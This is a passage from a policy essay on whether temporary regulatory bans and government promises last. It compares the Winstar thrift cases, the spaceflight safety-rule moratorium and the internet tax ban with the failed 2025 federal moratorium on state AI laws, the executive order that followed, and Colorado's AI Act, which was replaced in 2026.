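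Congress tightened the rules in 1989. Thrifts had to hold core capital of at least 3 percent of their assets, and they could no longer count goodwill toward it after a transition that ended in 1995. More than 500 thrifts reported failing at least one of the new capital requirements. Regulators seized the thrifts owned by two other buyers, Winstar and Statesman, while Glendale survived by raising private capital. All three companies sued.

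### A promise the government could break at a price

The government argued that a later Congress must be free to change banking law. The Supreme Court agreed but still held the government liable. The contracts left Congress free to tighten capital rules, but the government had promised these buyers a particular accounting treatment, and the Court read that as a promise to cover their losses if the law changed. The Court borrowed Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's comparison to someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow. That person cannot control the weather but can agree to pay if it stays dry.

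This reading let the U.S. Supreme Court avoid the old rule, applied in *Stone v. Mississippi*, that a government cannot bargain away its power to protect the public. The Court reasoned that awarding damages would leave that power intact, and that refusing them would make others less willing to contract with the government. Seven of the nine justices found the government liable, but only four joined the main opinion, one of them in part.

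The Court thought it would have been irrational for Glendale to risk its existence on current policy lasting without a contract, partly because regulators changed capital requirements so often. In return for their contracts, the thrift buyers had also taken over debts that the federal insurer would otherwise have had to cover.

The litigation lasted until December 2015, 26 years after Congress changed the law. The encyclopedia article *United States v. Winstar Corp* counts 122 cases involving 400 financial institutions, which together claimed $30 billion. FindLaw's *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis* (2001) reported estimates by some thrift lawyers that it could cost taxpayers $30–50 billion if the government lost every case.

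Actual awards appear to have been much smaller. By July 2000, 13 judgments and settlements had come to $1.158 billion. That sum probably includes a $909 million award to Glendale, which an appeals court later set aside; the final award was $381 million. Another large case ended in an award of $356 million. But in six of the 11 outcomes on the same encyclopedia article's incomplete list, the institution received nothing. Companies found it easier to prove that the government had broken a promise than to prove how much money they had lost as a result.

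Taxpayers paid the bill. The Justice Department's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* assigned it to a fund that had taken over the old insurer's obligations. Congress covered the fund's goodwill payments with an open-ended appropriation, according to the *Executive Management Report* of the FDIC, the agency that now insures bank deposits.

It is hard to tell from this case whether having to pay damages would deter a government from tightening its rules. Congress voted to tighten them in 1989, seven years before the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed damages, and it had a collapsing insurance fund to rescue. A legislature that knew in advance what the government would owe, and faced a danger less obvious than a $50 billion shortfall, might have waited.

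### The ban on safety rules for people in spacecraft

In 2004 Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration power over the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, but the same law suspended most of that power for eight years. Officials call the suspension a "learning period". A private company had first put a person into space that June, and Congress wanted to limit the regulatory burden on the new industry.

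The ban applies only to rules that protect the people on board. A company still needs a licence for each launch. To get one, it must show that the flight will not endanger people uninvolved in it, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The FAA also sets training and medical standards for crew, because a pilot who loses control could hurt people on the ground.

Spaceflight passengers get information about the risks instead of safety standards. Before taking a passenger's money, the company must tell the passenger in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must also explain the risks and the safety record of that type of vehicle, and the passenger must consent in writing. Passengers, companies and the government sign waivers of claims against one another.

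The ban has an exception, set out in the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*. If a licensed flight kills or seriously injures someone on board, or an unplanned event creates a high risk of such harm, the FAA may restrict or prohibit the design feature or operating practice that contributed. It must describe the incident when it issues the rule.

This is a narrow power. If a valve failed in flight and nearly killed the crew, the FAA could ban valves of that design, but it could not use the incident to write a general safety code for spacecraft. It also could not act on a flaw that engineers found on the ground, however dangerous, because the clause applies only after something has gone wrong during a flight.

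### The 2014 crash and the state of the ban in late 2026

SpaceShipTwo, which Virgin Galactic was developing to carry tourists, broke up over California during a test flight on 31 October 2014, killing one pilot and injuring the other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), the crash was the only event to have met the conditions of the trigger clause.

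The FAA issued no new rules. The clause permits the agency to act but does not require it to, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, recommended no additional regulation. The crash is therefore weak evidence that the clause fails, since there may have been no useful rule to write. Thirteen months after the crash, Congress extended the ban by seven and a half years.

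One fatal accident in 36 suborbital flights is a rate of 2.8 percent. American airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023. A single accident is too little data to estimate the risk of spaceflight precisely, but that risk is clearly much higher than the risk of taking an airliner.

Congress has moved the end date eight times, often at the last moment.

| Ban due to end | Extension became law | New end date |
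|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 14 February 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| 1 October 2015 | 30 September 2015 | 1 April 2016 |
| 1 April 2016 | 25 November 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| 1 October 2023 | 30 September 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| 1 January 2024 | 26 December 2023 | 9 March 2024 |
| 9 March 2024 | 8 March 2024 | 11 May 2024 |
| 11 May 2024 | 16 May 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| 1 January 2025 | 23 December 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

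The ban, originally set for eight years, will therefore have lasted 23 if Congress lets it end on the current date. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (updated 17 November 2026) treats another extension as an open question.

In 2023 the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. Congress had required the FAA to hire the research organisation RAND or an equivalent, and RAND also recommended letting the ban expire. The spaceflight companies on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously opposed letting it expire. The committee thought regulation should wait until flights were routine and frequent, which "could take decades". In April 2025 a committee of industry representatives and other experts also found no urgent need for a new framework.

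The companies' best argument is that early rules can lock in early technology. A senior SpaceX executive told the Senate that premature rules could slow the development of much safer designs. Companies also doubt that the FAA has enough staff to write good rules while it processes launch licences. Their argument that the industry should first agree on voluntary standards has weakened with time. GAO found that progress on those standards was slow. RAND found no sign that the ban had helped produce them, and the FAA suspects that the absence of regulation is one reason there are so few.

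Congress asked how to tell when the industry was ready. In 2017 the FAA listed indicators, such as how many companies were flying and whether insurers would cover them, but it set no thresholds, so each side can cite the same record as proof of its view. If the ban ends in 2028, the FAA will be allowed to propose rules, but they will take longer to come into force. In 2023 it expected to need about five years from its first formal consultation with the industry to a final rule.

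### From a three-year ban on internet taxes to a permanent one

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It also barred them from taxing online purchases more heavily than the same purchases in a shop, or from taxing a sale without crediting any tax already paid on it in another state. States that already taxed internet access could continue.

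The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) lists eight temporary extensions of the ban on state and local internet taxes, one of them for 11 days. Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016 as part of a trade enforcement law, which the Senate passed 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser's *Ban on state and local internet tax* (2016).

The ban also became broader. Some states had taxed early broadband connections over telephone lines, arguing that these were a telephone service. In 2004 Congress extended the ban to cover those connections, but left internet phone calls taxable. In 2007 it barred states that had voluntarily repealed their old taxes from bringing them back. Thirteen states had kept such taxes in 1998, but only seven still did by 2016, and Congress set their exemption to end in June 2020.

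States and localities gave up as much as $6.5 billion a year in revenue, if all of them would otherwise have applied their sales taxes to internet access. They had to raise that money elsewhere or spend less. Subscribers saved money, including wealthy ones who would have bought access anyway. The Congressional Research Service thinks the lower price probably brought some poorer households online, but reports that only about 6 percent of people who did not use the internet gave cost as the reason. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation* argued that each state should decide for itself whether to tax internet access.

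### Whether temporary bans expire

Congress has replaced 17 of the 18 end dates it set for these two bans, and neither ban has yet ended for good. The remaining date is 1 January 2028. Three times, Congress missed the deadline and revived a ban that had lapsed. The enactment dates in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023) show that the internet tax ban lapsed for several weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003. The spaceflight ban technically lapsed for five days in May 2024.

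An end date is supposed to make a ban's supporters win a new vote to keep it. They often won that vote without a separate debate, because Congress put the extension into a large bill it needed to pass for other reasons. The latest spaceflight extension was in the annual defence act, and several internet tax extensions were in laws that funded the government. By then, an industry had also grown up under each ban and wanted to keep it.

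The 17 dates are not independent tests, since some of the extensions were stopgaps that lasted only until Congress finished a larger bill. These two bans may also be unusual, because people looking for a precedent are more likely to remember a ban that lasted than one that quietly expired after three years. Even so, a legislator who accepts a ban because it is meant to be temporary takes a considerable risk that it will last.

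Repeated short extensions don't help investors much either. Between October 2023 and May 2024, a space company planning a vehicle that would fly for a decade could never count on more than about three months of protection. It had to guess what Congress would do next, and a fixed term is meant to remove that uncertainty.

The thrift buyers had promises lasting 25 to 40 years and courts willing to award damages, but Congress overrode the promises after eight years in Glendale's case and one in Statesman's. Legal strength apparently did not decide which promises lasted. Light capital rules were adding to losses that the federal government had to cover, and by 1989 those losses were too large to put off covering. The spaceflight and internet bans never cost the federal government anything comparable. States bore the cost of the internet tax ban, and few people had flown in private spacecraft.

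### The comparison with AI

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws cite the internet as a precedent. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act and to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which overrode state rules that kept companies out of the telephone business. They argue that in both cases Congress removed state barriers without replacing them with a new federal regime, and relied on existing law to deal with any harm. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer writes that Congress has used moratoria to promote new technologies before and should do so again. These precedents are real, but the harm at stake in each was different from that posed by AI.

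| Ban or promise | Who bears the harm | Did they agree to it? | Can rules tighten after harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory goodwill | Taxpayers, through the deposit insurer | No | Yes, if the government pays damages |
| Spaceflight | Passengers and crew | Yes, in writing | Yes, narrowly, through the trigger clause |
| Internet taxes | State and local budgets | No | Only if Congress changes the law |
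| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws | Users, and people who never chose to use AI | Often not | Only by federal action, or through general state laws |

The internet tax ban is the weakest guide to AI safety because it offers very little evidence about what happens when a government cannot write a safety rule. A missing tax does not cause accidents, so Congress needed no trigger clause. A state that loses revenue can raise another tax, and if Congress lifted the ban, the state could start collecting again the next month.

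The spaceflight ban restricts safety rules but still lets the government protect everyone outside the vehicle. A comparable AI law would exempt developers only from rules protecting their own informed customers. Governments could still regulate an AI system to protect a job applicant it screens out or a hospital whose network it helps someone attack, because neither consented to the risk. The ten-year proposal was much broader because it would have stopped states from enforcing laws aimed at AI, regardless of whom those laws protected. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

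Frazier and Thierer reply that Congress and federal agencies would remain free to regulate AI. In that respect the proposal was less restrictive than the spaceflight ban, which binds the federal safety regulator. But the FAA can use its trigger clause without waiting for Congress, whereas under the AI proposal a state that discovered a new danger would have had to rely on its general laws or persuade the federal government to act.

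## The attempt to bar state AI laws for ten years

The House of Representatives passed the ban on state AI laws on 22 May 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Less than six weeks later, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters had argued that AI companies and their investors needed years of settled rules. The Trump administration has since pursued the same aim without Congress, through an executive order and federal agencies.

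### What the House text covered

The ban was one clause in a 1,038-page budget bill, next to $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise federal computers with commercial AI. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the clause. For ten years, no state or local government could have enforced any existing or new law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed AI laws, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought few would pass laws they could not enforce.

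The term "automated decision system" covered much more than chatbots. It included any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists privacy laws in 17 states that let people opt out of automated profiling, bans on rent-setting software in Colorado and three cities, and laws that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

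Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, thought the proposed ban would probably block an Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI in hiring and might block Texas's general privacy law. He expected New Hampshire's limits on state agencies' use of AI to remain in force because they did not seem to regulate interstate commerce. Cantwell thought even those limits were at risk where an agency bought its AI from a company.

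The ban would also have stopped states from enforcing most safety rules for frontier AI developers. Haykel cited New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill. Under the ban, California would have had to wait until July 2035 to enforce SB 53, the frontier safety law it enacted later in 2025. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, considers SB 53 a light burden because it requires the kind of safety protocols that every frontier developer already publishes.

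The House version exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that this exemption was added late. A state could therefore have kept an AI rule by making violations a crime, which would have given states a reason to choose the harshest form of enforcement.

The other exemption had three conditions. A state law had to have the main purpose and effect of making AI easier to deploy. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, unless they came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable technologies the same way. Any fee had to reflect costs. Supporters said this exemption protected general laws against fraud and discrimination, but the drafters joined the conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all three. On a literal reading, an ordinary fraud statute would fail the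 first condition, because its main purpose is not to make AI easier to deploy. A court might have held that such a statute does not "regulate" AI, but companies would have had good reason to litigate the point.

Companies faced some uncertainty too. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) notes that the text left unclear whether states could penalise conduct from the ban period once the ban ended. Representative Jay Obernolte, who defended the ban in committee, hoped it would not need to last the full ten years, which would not have reassured an investor who wanted a ten-year promise.

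### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

Republicans had put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of such bills, unless 60 senators agree to waive the rule. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal grants.

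Cruz's first version would have denied states that regulated AI any money from a $42 billion programme for building broadband networks (Insurance Journal, 2025). A later version added $500 million to the programme and, according to Cruz, applied the condition only to the new money. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted that a funding condition was budgetary. Haykel notes that the Senate text also dropped the exemption for criminal penalties.

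In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) read the later version differently from Cruz. Another clause let the Commerce Department take back broadband grants, new or existing, from any state that broke the condition. A state that accepted some of the $500 million and then enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could lose its entire allocation.

Cantwell went further in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, arguing that even states that refused the new money would have to comply. She gave the example of Utah, which had been awarded $317 million and already required businesses to disclose when customers were dealing with generative AI. An equal split of the new money among the 56 states and territories in the programme would have given each about $9 million. On Bullock and Arnold's reading, Utah would have risked its $317 million only if it accepted its share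 of the new money, whereas on Cantwell's it would have risked the $317 million even if it refused.

Bullock and Arnold also thought that companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing a banned law, as courts have let airlines do under a similar federal statute. That would have made the promise stronger, because companies would not have had to rely on federal officials to enforce it.

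But a funding condition binds only states that want the money. Bullock quotes two critics who observed that small conservative states with large rural populations needed the broadband grants, while California and New York could afford to refuse them. The condition was therefore weakest in California, the state that most worried supporters of the ban. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, favoured a pause in state AI laws but called the link to broadband "a bad precedent" in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD*.

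### The five-year compromise and the vote

By late June, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online and her state's musicians. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the ban to five years. It exempted laws on child online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, provided they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

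Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that this proviso would probably defeat the exemptions. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI copies of their voices, burdens AI companies almost exclusively, so a court could easily find the burden disproportionate. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected that reading and predicted the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI rules as general laws. It called a five-year pause "a good start".

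Blackburn abandoned the deal the next evening and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the ban. In the result that the Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban.

The vote count exaggerates how unpopular the ban was among senators, because they had little to gain by voting to keep it once the deal had collapsed. Even Cruz voted to delete it, after saying that the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, said that it had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier (both quoted in Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

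### The investors' case

Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, came closest to the economists' argument about commitment. In AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), he wrote that legislators' freedom to regulate can discourage investment. By suspending that freedom in the states, the ban "trades legislative flexibility for market certainty". He gave it two cheers instead of three because ten years seemed too long. Five might be "the sweet spot", which would give Congress enough time to study AI and write a national law. Rinehart described the ban as stopping only new AI-specific laws, which understated how much flexibility states would lose under the House text.

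Other supporters worried more about the number of different rules. Thierer told a House subcommittee that state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. He asked members to imagine a founder in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions and compliance requirements. He said a moratorium would give such founders "breathing space".

*Federal Preemption and AI Regulation* (Stout, 2025), which argues for ICLE's side of the debate, explains why small companies might suffer most. Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed, and a company that sells nationally pays it again for each state. If each state's rules cost any company $200,000 in legal work and audits, complying in twenty states would cost $4 million. That is 40 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million a year and 0.04 percent for one that takes in $10 billion.

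Costs multiply like this only when states require different things. If twenty states require the same kind of safety report in varying detail, a company can write the most detailed version and send it to all of them. Most bills never become law, either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state proposals aimed at AI developers mostly concerned transparency, and that no state had followed Colorado in passing a sweeping AI law.

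In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) say the complaint "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys and food cope with local rules, and AI companies already comply with stricter European ones. This argument applies better to large companies than to the founder Thierer describes.

The patchwork argument supports a single national rule, which Congress could tighten whenever it learned of a new danger, but it does not by itself justify barring state rules for ten years. To justify the ten-year bar, supporters need Rinehart's argument that investors will spend more if states cannot change the terms, or Stout's argument that governments should wait because they know too little.

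Stout applies the idea of option value, which holds that when a mistake would be harmful and hard to reverse, it can be better to wait for more information before acting. He fears that a bad law will hold back innovation long after the law becomes obsolete. But a state can amend a bad law, as Colorado did before its own took effect, whereas it cannot undo a serious accident. Waiting also helps only those who can act on what they learn, and the House text would have largely prevented states from doing so for ten years.

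### No federal rule in return

Steyer complained that the ban would have stopped states from protecting people while "offering nothing in return at the federal level". Thierer and Stout replied that fraud, product liability and civil rights laws would still apply to AI. This is a good answer for many familiar harms, such as housing discrimination, which can break the same law whether or not the landlord uses software.

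This approach works less well for a disaster. Stout favours these laws partly because they act mainly after harm has occurred, but a company can pay compensation only up to what it owns and has insured. If a developer with $2 billion in assets and insurance caused $50 billion of damage, its victims would recover at most 4 percent of their losses. Stout says that existential risks are a matter for Congress, but the ban did not require Congress to do anything about them.

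In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) accepts that Congress can sensibly override state law without writing new federal rules. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 did so for airlines' prices, routes and services, after decades of experience with air travel. It left states free to regulate many other things, such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. The AI ban covered almost everything a state might do specifically about AI and, in Bullock's words, "replaced it with nothing".

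He also doubts that anyone could have divided authority over AI sensibly for the next ten years. In the 1880s, power stations had to stand within a few miles of their customers. Alternating current later let companies send electricity much further, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales. A legislator in 1890 could not have known that a national wholesale market would need a regulator. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, similarly objects that the ban on state AI laws "projected a federal choice across a decade".

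Rinehart answers that a ban would force Congress to act, because members can avoid hard decisions as long as they can point to the laws states are passing. That might have worked, but the ban would also have given the industry what it wanted before Congress wrote any safety rules. Bullock points out that, outside reconciliation, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to pass a ban, and so had to offer some federal AI policy in exchange. Passing the ban first would have given up that bargaining position.

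### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise sought support for adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). President Trump backed him, writing that overregulation by states threatened the AI investment driving the economy. By early December Scalise had conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban. Reason (2025) named Republican opponents in both chambers and judged that a separate bill would not get the 60 Senate votes it needed.

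On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tells federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold money from states that have them. An executive order cannot override a state law, and Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that this one does not claim to.

The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to sue states over their AI laws. One suggested argument is that some of these laws burden trade between states so heavily that they violate the Constitution, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court generally confined such challenges to laws that deliberately favour a state's own businesses, which state AI laws seldom do.

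An older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), lets courts strike down a law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. It concerned an Arizona rule about where to pack cantaloupes, which the Court distinguished from safety laws. Bullock therefore expects the main frontier safety laws to survive.

The task force can also argue that existing federal regulations override a state law, but few federal AI regulations exist for it to cite. Companies could bring the same challenge, but in December 2025 Bullock knew of none that had brought one against the best-known state laws.

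He thinks the threat to withhold money is more likely to influence states. The order directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would be denied broadband money intended for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Bullock cites an estimate that this money exceeds $21 billion. Other agencies had to look for grants they could lawfully withhold. As with the Senate's condition, this puts the most pressure on states that depend on federal grants.

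A leaked draft of the order criticised California's SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. The final order dropped both passages. Bullock saw this as a small gain for AI safety, though he still thought SB 53 would probably be a target.

### The White House framework and the FTC's proposal

The order also called for a draft national policy that Congress could enact. On 20 March 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, a non-binding recommendation for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

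The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain how the federal law against deceptive business practices overrides certain state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. It described a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers both sides and still described the statement as a proposal in late November. Even a final statement would not stop a state from enforcing its law. A company that relied on the statement could still face penalties if a court disagreed with the commission.

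### Whether these promises could reassure an investor

| Measure | Whom it binds | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, removed by the Senate | Every state and local government | Ten years pass, or Congress repeals it |
| Senate funding condition, also removed | States that take the money | The term ends, Congress repeals it, or a state gives up the money |
| Executive Order 14365 | Federal officials | Any president revokes it |
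| White House framework of March 2026 | Nobody | The White House can drop it at any time |
| FTC policy statement, if adopted | Nobody outside the commission | The commission withdraws it, or a court rejects its reasoning |

The House ban would have been the strongest of these promises, but less secure than one might expect of a statute. Republicans used reconciliation to avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and a later majority could probably have repealed the funding condition the same way, since the parliamentarian had accepted it as budgetary.

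An executive order is much weaker. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about three years after he signed the order, and a successor could revoke it on the first day. The FTC's statement would be similarly easy to reverse, because the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets a president dismiss the commissioners at will.

An investor planning ten years ahead in December 2025 had to allow for two presidential elections. If the order had an even chance of surviving each one, it had only a one in four chance of lasting the decade. Suppose, as in the example at the beginning, that a company will build only if it puts the chance of tighter rules below 0.75. Without federal action, it puts that chance at 0.85. Suppose also that a federal measure lasting ten years would cut the chance to 0.5 and, for simplicity, that one ending early would make no difference.

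With the order, the chance of tightening is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.85, or about 0.76, so the company still does not build. With a statute that had the same effect on states but an 80 percent chance of lasting, the chance of tightening would be 0.57, and the company would build.

The order could matter more to a company that expects to recover its money before 2029. It might also have lasting effects if a state repealed a law to keep its grants, or if the task force won in court. A ruling that the Constitution forbids some kind of state AI law would still stand after the president left office. By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to such a ruling.

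## Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 and replaced before it took effect

Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI law in May 2024, postponed it in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. The state had no obligation to keep the law, and within a month of its signing the officials responsible for it were promising to loosen it. Companies that had prepared for the original law stood to lose part of what they had spent.

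### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", meaning the use of AI in ways that unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It divided duties between developers, which build or substantially modify such systems, and deployers, which use them. If an employer bought software that ranked job applicants, the software company was the developer and the employer was the deployer.

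The developer and the employer both had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The developer had to tell the employer what data it had trained the system on, what the system's limits were and how it had tested for discrimination. The employer had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact at least once a year. It had to warn applicants before using the software to help make a decision. If it rejected someone, it had to give the main reasons and allow an appeal, with a human reviewer where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions.

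In return, companies that complied got some legal protection, which was worth the expense only as long as the law lasted. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and in an enforcement case the court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had followed these steps. A company that found and fixed its own violation also had a defence if it followed a recognised standard, such as the AI risk framework published by the federal standards agency NIST.

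### A signature with reservations

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the law "with reservations" on 17 May 2024 and warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked on an identical bill with a senator in Connecticut, but Connecticut's governor threatened a veto and Colorado went ahead alone. Polis told reporters he was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect until February 2026, which left "ample time for any improvements", as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported.

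The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the law rushed, vague and very broad. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, welcomed it as a critical first step. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the law's enforcement provisions were very weak but considered the law as good as he could hope for.

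About 200 business leaders wrote to the governor to object, according to Colorado Politics (2024). On 13 June, less than four weeks after the signing, the governor, the attorney general and the sponsor published a letter promising the industry that they would revise the law before it took effect (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). They said they would narrow its definition of AI, move duties away from small companies that merely used AI, and rely on investigations after the fact instead of disclosure in advance. They also said they would "remain open to delays".

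One of the three men had signed the law, another had sponsored it and the third had the power to enforce it. After their letter, companies had good reason to doubt that the law would take effect as written.

### Postponement, lawsuits and repeal

Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* reports that legislators could not agree on a revision in either their regular session or a special session in 2025. They therefore moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note*, 2025). Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis worried about the cost to state and local governments as well as to businesses. He had also backed the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which would have stopped Colorado from enforcing the law he had signed.

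xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, a date given in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It argued that the law violated free speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department objected that the law made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

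Three days later the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) approved a joint request from xAI and the attorney general to pause enforcement. The order also covered any replacement passed in that session. It protects companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on a new xAI motion to block the law.

The deadline for that motion is unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) puts it at 11 June 2026, which is 28 days after Polis signed the replacement. But the order can also be read as giving xAI until 28 days after final rules are adopted under the replacement, in which case the pause could run into 2027.

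The replacement was still under deliberation on 1 May, passed on 12 May and became law on 14 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Rodriguez sponsored this law too.

The rewrite began before xAI sued, though the lawsuits may have hurried the legislature. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Polis had released draft language in March. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to wider concern about overregulation, including the federal campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's agreement to delay parts of its own AI Act.

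Colorado would not necessarily have lost in court. A federal judge had already refused to block a California training-data law that xAI had challenged, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado changed its law before any judge ruled on the merits.

### Old and new duties compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, and it drops legal services from the list of such decisions.

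| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; general discrimination law still applies |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, limits, training data, and how they tested for and reduced discrimination | Uses, limits, training data, instructions and important updates |
| What companies publish | How they manage the risk of discrimination | No such statement |
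| Risk management programme | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | Not required |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | An explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
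| Violations | A defence for companies that find and fix their own | 60 days to fix most violations, until 2030 |
| Who can enforce it | The attorney general | The attorney general |

A few changes favour consumers. The new law protects people outside Colorado who apply for opportunities there, while the old one covered only residents. A human reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply defer to the software. The law also voids contracts that make a developer pay for a deployer's unlawful discrimination, or the reverse.

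The state does not seem to expect much enforcement work. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the law would require two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

### Correction or retreat

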